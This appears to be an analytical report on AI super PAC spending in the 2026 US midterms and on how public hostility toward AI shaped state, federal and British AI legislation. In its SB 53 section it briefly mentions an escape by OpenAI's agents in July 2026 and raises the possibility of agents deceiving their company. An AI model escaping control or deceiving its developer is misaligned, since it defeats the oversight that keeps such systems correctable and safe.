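Published totals for the whole campaign range from $72.3 million to $250 million, mainly because some include cryptocurrency groups. Two other common figures measure something narrower or different. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives one of the totals for AI groups alone and describes Leading the Future's finances.

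| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, in primaries only |
| $72.3 million | Gage | AI groups' reported spending for or against candidates, up to November 6 |
| $79 million | Stan | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
| About $100 million | Stan | Leading the Future's funds at its launch |
| $250 million | White | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

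Cryptocurrency groups spent $170 million of White's $250 million total. That leaves $80 million for AI, almost the same as Stan's figure, which comes from a tracker that White runs. Gage relies on a different tracker, which may include fewer groups. These totals all predate the groups' reports due to the Federal Election Commission on December 3.

Estimates for a single race vary too. Gage found in federal records that Leading the Future had spent $3.2 million to support Darline Graham, White counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money, and Stan reported $4.8 million.

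Leading the Future's $100 million is a poor guide to what it spent on candidates. It had just over $20 million left after the election, so if it received the full $100 million, it spent nearly $80 million. Yet the industry's side reported spending only $27.9 million for or against candidates. Staff and other costs must account for some of the difference, and some donors may not have paid everything they promised. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. If some of that money paid for campaigning, the industry's reported total is too low.

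Cryptocurrency also explains why estimates of spending on competitive races differ. In late October, Sledge calculated that AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. But White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that nearly three-quarters of crypto and AI money went to competitive races. Husted's defeat in Ohio's Senate race was mainly a defeat for cryptocurrency donors, whose groups spent $64 million trying to save him. That was more than two-thirds of the $92.4 million that crypto and AI groups together spent on general-election races rated "Toss-up" or "Lean", according to White, in *Election results*.

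### What the advertisements said

Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report that Merchant (2026) quotes in *A generative election*. By August, candidates in both parties were accusing opponents of ignoring communities' concerns about data center construction, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

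The best-known example came from South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline". Andrews's ads portrayed Graham as a puppet of President Trump who cared more about promoting his data center than about lowering the cost of living, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). This message could appeal to people who had no opinion about AI but were unhappy with Trump or prices.

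Supporters of AI also appealed to party loyalty. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future bought an advertisement for Senator Roger Marshall that promoted AI and warned that politicians like Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". AI groups spent only $81,000 on Marshall, so his defeat is weak evidence of whether the argument worked.

These advertisements tied AI to existing partisan disputes. Andrews's message was about Trump and living costs, while the Kansas message was about two left-wing politicians. A voter could agree with either message without knowing whether the candidate wanted companies to test their models for dangerous abilities.

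Advertisements about data centers may not have worked well. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that campaign operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that such messages were doing poorly, and that some candidates moved to other topics. Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising also tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason suggests that Democrats couldn't stand out by opposing data centers once their Republican opponents did so too. Alternatively, Democrats in conservative districts may have used the issue more often, because it appealed to Republicans, and done worse because their districts were harder to win.

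### Alex Bores and Scott Wiener

Two state legislators who wrote bills on severe AI risks ran for the House. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, entered the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

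Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, came second to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result wasn't a vote against regulating AI. It is also unclear whether money decided the race, since Public First had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which would mean that Leading the Future helped publicize its opponents' cause.

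Sledge suggests that the New York race also led AI companies' donors to keep a lower profile, which would help explain why they avoided close races in the fall. Making an example of one politician works only if it frightens others. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores could conclude that an AI bill attracts millions of dollars in attacks, or that it attracts even more money in support.

Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the vetoed SB 1047, won San Francisco's House seat with support from Public First. His victory is only weak evidence that voters wanted such a law, because a Democrat was almost certain to win the seat and Wiener was already well known for his work on housing. In practical terms, the AI safety field gains a member of Congress with experience drafting rules on catastrophic risk.

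### Did hostility toward AI decide any races?

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. *Reason* cites this result as evidence that the midterms were a "data center election". The Center for AI Safety had reason to welcome the result, but in its newsletter, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls AI's effect on congressional races unclear and notes that even more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

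In other polls, very few voters put AI first. In NBC's October survey, 3% named AI data centers as the country's most important issue. Mills reports that a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal ranked AI last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. These figures are compatible with the 56%, because the exit poll evidently let voters call several issues major, while the other two polls asked what mattered most. Reason points out that a voter who is angry about electricity bills might have named the cost of living. But neither kind of question shows how many people would have voted differently if AI hadn't been an issue.

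CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats, but most Republicans opposed one too and still voted for Republicans. Stanford's Nathaniel Persily saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted on local data center measures. Where such a measure was on the ballot, Republicans could vote against the data center and still support their party's candidate.

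Suppose a district has 100,000 voters and 56,000 of them call AI a major factor. If one in 50 of those people switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of AI, 1,120 votes would change sides and the margin would shift by 2,240 votes, or about 2.2 percentage points. That is enough to decide a race the Democrat won by one point, but not one won by six.

Voters had many reasons besides AI to switch parties. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) surveyed 3,000 midterm voters for *The Receipts*, and 60% put inflation and the cost of living among the five issues that most affected their vote. The figure was 67% among people who had voted for Trump in 2024 and for at least one Democrat in 2026. CBS News (2026) attributed Republican losses to economic issues. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes an Associated Press survey of all 50 states in which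 most voters seemed exhausted and exasperated by Trump.

A poll for Climate Power, an environmental group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But Democrats led on every issue except immigration in NBC's exit poll, as Knox reports in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (2026).

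The size of the Democratic wave makes individual upsets hard to interpret. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026) notes that the country voted a little over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. A Democrat who beat expectations by four points therefore outperformed by about as much as Democrats in general.

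Newsweek's evidence has the same problem. It rated every member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were boosters. But Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, so any Democratic wave would unseat many boosters, even if AI didn't affect anyone's vote. To show that being a booster hurt Republicans, Newsweek would need to report how many of those who survived close races were boosters too.

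Party also explains most of the AI groups' results. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. If voters had mainly wanted to punish candidates backed by AI industry money, he should have struggled to win, though many voters may not have known who was paying for the advertisements.

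The Democratic wave explains the defeat of Representative Jimmy Gomez least well of all the results. Gomez is a Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, and a good year for his party shouldn't have hurt him. Hostility to AI money may have contributed, but so may local issues or a wish for someone new, and one race isn't enough evidence to tell which mattered.

### How to separate AI from the wave

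Researchers could match precincts near a proposed data center with similar precincts farther away in the same district, then compare how much the Republican vote share fell between 2024 and 2026. Voters in both groups would have had the same candidates and the same national campaign. If the share fell by nine points near the site and seven elsewhere, anger about the data center could explain about two points, and the other seven would reflect the wave and whatever else affected the whole district. Developers don't choose sites at random, so researchers would also have to check that both groups had been moving in the same direction in earlier elections.

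This would measure the effect of a nearby building, though, not of hostility toward AI in general. To measure the broader effect, researchers could compare Republicans with pro-AI records to Republicans with skeptical ones in districts that had voted similarly in 2024. If the pro-AI Republicans lost eight points on average and the skeptics lost seven, a pro-AI record could have decided only the closest races. A campaign could also show a random half of a group of voters an advertisement about AI and the other half one about prices, then ask them all how they planned to vote.

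Public First and Leading the Future both spent money on the elections. Public First's Brad Carson said, "We showed our might", while Leading the Future is looking ahead to 2028. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Candidates may be more cautious about accepting AI money next time, whether or not it lost anyone a seat this year. Voters want action on AI, even if few of them voted because of it. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

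## What public hostility has changed in AI legislation

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and many states had passed laws of their own. Public anger at AI companies doesn't explain all of this activity, because legislators also listen to experts, donors and the companies themselves.

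There is good reason to credit hostility with a result if people hostile to AI or its makers lobbied on a measure, legislators then cited their complaints as a reason for acting, and the text or the vote then changed in the direction the campaigners wanted. A bill that merely passed while people were angry about AI might have passed anyway.

This test can mislead in both directions. A senator who opposes a bill to please a donor may talk about children because it sounds better. If fear of angry voters keeps a legislator from introducing a bill, there is no text or vote to examine. Passing the test is therefore strong evidence but not proof, and failing it means only that nobody has shown an effect.

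### Hollywood and SB 1047

In September 2024, more than 125 actors, directors and musicians asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic AI risks. The bill would have let the state attorney general hold developers liable for harm caused by models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

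The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, campaigned for California's AI safety bill. It had never before campaigned for an AI bill that didn't directly concern its own industry, The Verge reported in *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*. Some of its members supported the bill without sharing the fears behind it. The comedian Adam Conover dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing", but thought the billionaires who run the AI industry were causing real risks.

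The campaign seemed well placed to succeed. In a YouGov poll reported by Fortune (2024), nearly 80% of voters nationally supported the bill. One signatory, the director J.J. Abrams, had given $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign. Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also said he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days.

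That month Newsom had signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA supported, AB 2602 and AB 1836, according to Digital Trends. They restrict digital replicas of living and dead performers. Before the veto, a person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that some of them suspected Newsom of signing the replica bills with great fanfare so that he could reject the bigger one. Nobody can check his motives, but he did sign the protections performers wanted for themselves and veto the bill they had supported on everyone's behalf.

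SB 1047 therefore fails the test. Hollywood's letter can't be why the legislature passed the bill either, because the letter came after the August vote.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

The strongest evidence that hostility changed a legislative result comes from the US Senate in July 2025. Republican leaders had put the moratorium on state AI laws, originally set to last ten years, into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Such a bill can pass with a simple majority, but only if its provisions have a budgetary purpose, so Senator Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, tied the moratorium to federal grants. Axios (2025) reported that this backfired because opponents could warn that a state that regulated AI might lose its share of a $42 billion broadband program.

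Democrats all opposed the moratorium, and Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so four Republican votes would be enough to remove it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was its loudest Republican critic, and on the last weekend in June Cruz reached a compromise with her. The ban would last five years, with exemptions meant to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act and state child safety laws (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The ELVIS Act restricts AI copies of an artist's voice, and Nashville's country music industry had championed it.

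Under the compromise, a state law would keep its exemption only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In a letter, 130 organizations pointed out that this condition could still block laws protecting children. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thinks the letter made Blackburn reconsider. Cruz wouldn't remove the phrase, and Blackburn abandoned the deal on June 30.

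Conservative activists were also pressuring senators. At 8 a.m. that Monday, the lawyer Mike Davis phoned Steve Bannon and asked to take over the first hour of his show, according to Nguyen, a reporter for The Verge. Davis urged viewers to call their senators and reject "AI amnesty" for Big Tech, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). A week earlier, he had argued that the moratorium would let technology companies censor conservatives (Axios, 2025). Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot maker over her son's suicide, also wrote to lawmakers the week before the vote.

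Blackburn, a decisive senator, gave an explanation that closely matched these groups' complaints. She said the provision could let Big Tech continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. Within a day, she and the Democrat Maria Cantwell had proposed deleting the moratorium and the Senate had done so, after 4 a.m. on Tuesday.

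The 99-1 vote makes opposition to the moratorium look stronger than it was. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, other Republicans had little reason to defend a losing provision, and even Cruz voted to delete it. Some opponents also had reasons unrelated to AI, such as broadband funding and states' rights. The Senate Commerce Committee counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general against the moratorium in *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, though Blackburn (2025) put the number of attorneys general at 37 in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*.

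Still, Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, agreed that hostility had been decisive in its defeat. Thierer, who works at the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, told the Associated Press that Republican animosity toward Big Tech was "the differentiating factor". He had no obvious reason to credit his opponents, although he may have found it easier to blame their anger than to admit faults in his own idea.

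Safety advocates benefited from this victory but were nearly left out. Cruz's compromise mentioned children and artists but didn't mention rules for frontier developers. If he had dropped the phrase about undue burdens, Blackburn might have kept to the deal. States could then have lost the power to regulate the most capable models for five years, while Tennessee kept its protection for singers.

The vote also set back some of those who won it. Zweifel-Keegan reported that Republican committee leaders' frustration with Blackburn had made two federal bills she supported, the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, less likely to advance. The NO FAKES Act would protect people's voices and likenesses nationally.

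### What experts and companies did to SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed a weaker successor, SB 53, exactly a year later, on September 29, 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

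The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve help with a weapon, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

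A committee of experts that Newsom convened after his veto outlined SB 53. In June 2025 it recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. SB 53 turned companies' existing voluntary safety commitments into law, according to a press release on the California State Senate website from the office of Scott Wiener, the bill's author.

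Legislators then weakened the bill in response to companies' objections, removing the audits even though the experts had stressed independent evaluation. They also narrowed some reporting categories to incidents that actually caused harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A company might therefore not have to report an escape like the one by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which apparently injured nobody, unless the agents had deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

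People hostile to AI companies lobbied for SB 53. The committee's list of supporters included California's labor federation, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, AI safety groups and Anthropic, but not SAG-AFTRA. More than 20 technology and youth-safety groups also wrote to Newsom, comparing the bill to guardrails that might have protected children from social media. But the bill's text moved closer to what the industry wanted while they were lobbying, so SB 53 doesn't show that public hostility changed the legislation.

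The earlier campaign may have helped keep the subject alive. After the veto, Wiener said on the California State Senate website that the debate had brought in people from Hollywood, women's groups and youth activism. Newsom might have found it harder to drop the issue after so many of his supporters had asked him to act. But he also had a large AI industry to regulate and expert support for doing so. The final bill was also mild enough that even a prominent critic of SB 1047 gave it a 75% chance of becoming law, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

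### How New York's RAISE Act changed

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to scale it back after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. Her first proposal replaced almost all of its text with language from SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislative leaders refused and recovered some of what she had cut.

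Gov. Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it the following year. The final version requires large developers to plan for severe risks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

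| Provision | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| SB 53: revenue at which the main duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| SB 53: maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act: how it identifies large developers | Cost of computing | Revenue above $500 million |
| RAISE Act: maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
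| RAISE Act: deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |

One violation would cost a company at California's revenue threshold at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's change to the revenue threshold as part of the deal between Hochul and legislative leaders.

The companies failed mainly on the reporting deadline. They or their allies pushed hard for a 15-day deadline, as in California, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). Legislators held out for a 72-hour limit, but artists, parents and angry voters get no credit in any of these accounts. The RAISE Act's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, already wanted a strong law on severe risks. Bargaining among them, the governor and the industry explains the act better than public hostility does.

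### Laws for children and performers

Hostile groups have had more success with laws about their own complaints. SAG-AFTRA was a driving force behind California's two replica bills, which built on terms the union had won in its 2023 strike. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’* reports that in October 2025 Newsom signed another law the union supported, SB 683, which lets courts order someone to take down an unauthorized replica while a case is in progress. Tennessee's musicians had already won the ELVIS Act.

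These laws come close to meeting the test. Performers lobbied for them, politicians praised them as protection for performers, and the provisions address the harms performers had described. It is harder to show that legislators would have done nothing without the lobbying, because impersonating a famous singer also offends people who don't object to AI.

Child-safety laws can matter even to legislators who otherwise like AI. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that when she heard of the moratorium, she first thought it would undo a law Texas had just passed to protect children. The legislature wouldn't meet again in regular session for two years. The sponsors of such a law have a reason to fight any federal rule that would cancel it. Safety advocates gained allies in 2025 partly because of laws that had nothing to do with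 catastrophic risk.

### Britain's missing AI bill

In Britain, the creators' dispute became linked to a planned law on advanced AI. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the aim but named no bill.

That December the government proposed to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. Musicians, writers and newspapers campaigned against this. In the House of Lords, Beeban Kidron, a film director, proposed amending an unrelated data bill to make AI companies disclose which works they had used. The Lords repeatedly voted for versions of this requirement, but the House of Commons removed it each time. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025 without the requirement, though ministers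 had to promise reports on copyright and AI.

Creators changed the government's position. After they lobbied and members of both houses repeated their arguments, ministers gave up the opt-out as their preferred policy. Creators failed to get the disclosure rule they wanted, so the campaign was better at stopping a change in copyright law than at adding a new duty.

The copyright dispute's effect on AI safety legislation is less clear. By the summer of 2025, ministers were considering a broader AI bill that would cover both copyright and safety, and had delayed it until at least the next session of Parliament. A bill limited to frontier models might have moved faster than one that also had to settle a dispute between technology companies and much of Britain's creative sector. But the safety bill was already late before the Lords' votes, and ministers were reportedly reluctant at that time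 to break with the Trump administration on AI. Copyright may therefore have prolonged the delay rather than started it. The government still hadn't introduced the promised bill when PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched through London in February 2026.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The campaign for preemption continued after the Senate's vote. Trump's December 2025 order to sue states over their AI laws can't repeal those laws by itself, so companies that want one national standard still need Congress or the courts.

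Newer proposals offer federal safety rules in exchange for limits on the states. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override would apply to laws on AI development, and the draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports.

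This draft was stronger on audits than SB 53. Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it anyway, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Democrats' quick response suggests that many had already made up their minds, so the unions' objections may have confirmed their decision more than caused it.

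*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. News of the draft emerged six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. His warning had made AI much more prominent, but negotiators would have needed more than a few days to settle on such provisions, so public alarm probably made the draft more urgent without doing as much to shape what was in it.

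Blackburn has tried to combine child safety and AI rules. On July 20, she and Cruz met Trump to discuss a package built around the Kids Online Safety Act, but left without his final endorsement, IAPP reports. The two senators had fallen out over preemption in 2025, and a year later they were negotiating again, with children's safety as the package's main appeal.

Hostility has also affected what the White House asks of Congress. In its March 2026 plan, the administration asked lawmakers to protect households from higher electricity bills, a central complaint of people fighting data centers. It preferred to leave copyright, which divided lawmakers, to the courts, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). The administration could address the complaint about bills without making companies change how they train models, but satisfying artists who want companies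 to ask permission before using their work would require that change.

### Government access to new models

In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, asked him to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before companies released them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the prevailing view in the White House was that light regulation would help America win the AI race. Yet in June Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release.

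The order may not have been a response to Bannon and the other signatories, despite its timing. It disclaimed any licensing requirement, so they didn't get the approval process they wanted. The administration's other actions that month also look more like national security policy than a response to populists. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

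In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what companies agreed to, or whether the letter from Trump's allies influenced the terms. Judging by the public evidence, people who oppose AI because of jobs, art or electricity had little influence on the framework.

The proposals Dario Amodei published in November owe even less to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause but proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

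Amodei's plan follows the concerns of safety researchers, and nothing in it would pay illustrators or lower electricity bills. Employees of AI companies had already called in July for ways to pace AI development. Public alarm may still have affected his timing, since his first call for a slowdown came days after Coxon's resignation.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Many AI Populists share his suspicion of the companies, though unlike him they want stricter rules. The charge has some merit. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it told legislators that the bill would formalize practices that it and other leading companies already followed, so they would have to change little to comply. A compulsory wait, by contrast, would delay whichever company had just built the strongest model. Congress could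 also reduce the risk of capture by having people with no stake in the companies write the tests.

### Is hostility better at blocking laws than at writing them?

| Subject | State laws | Congress | Part played by hostile groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Laws in Texas, Arkansas and elsewhere | Kids Online Safety Act stalled; GUARD Act approved in committee | Helped save state laws from the moratorium |
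| Likeness | ELVIS Act in Tennessee; AB 2602, AB 1836 and SB 683 in California | Take It Down Act passed, covering intimate images; NO FAKES Act stalled | Musicians and actors pushed for the main state laws |
| Copyright | A law in Arkansas | No law on AI training | Lobbied and sued, but won no federal rule |
| Frontier-model safety | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Several drafts, no law | Supported bills without shaping their final terms |

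Hostility toward AI can help produce laws as well as block them, and performers have helped to write several. They haven't obtained strict rules for frontier models or a national law on AI training. The likeness laws mostly limit what people may do with a finished product, and a company can obey them while building any model it likes. A rule that requires consent for training data, or an audit before release, would affect how companies make the product, so they have more reason to fight it. In these cases, the cost to companies is a better predictor of which laws passed than the amount of public anger.

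Any group, including the industry, also finds it easier to block a bill than to pass one. Suppose a bill needs a committee's approval and a full vote in each of two chambers, followed by the governor's signature. If its supporters have an independent 70% chance of winning at each of these five steps, the bill has only about a 17% chance of becoming law, because opponents need to win only once. AI companies used this advantage against SB 1047, as parents, musicians and conservatives did against the moratorium.

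The 2025 vote against a federal moratorium on state AI laws did more for frontier safety than any law that groups hostile to AI have helped to write. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December. A moratorium might have made both laws costly or impossible to enforce. People who were mainly worried about singers and children helped defeat it, so safety advocates could still pursue state laws.

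The same people could now stand in the way of a stronger federal law. Some safety advocates might accept a bill that let the federal government block dangerous models in return for canceling state laws, but it would threaten the protections that parents and performers have already won. *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis 2026) reports that after the midterms the industry expected Democrats to resist Republican efforts to override state laws. Their resistance would help protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but make it harder to trade them for a national law with audits and the power to stop a release.
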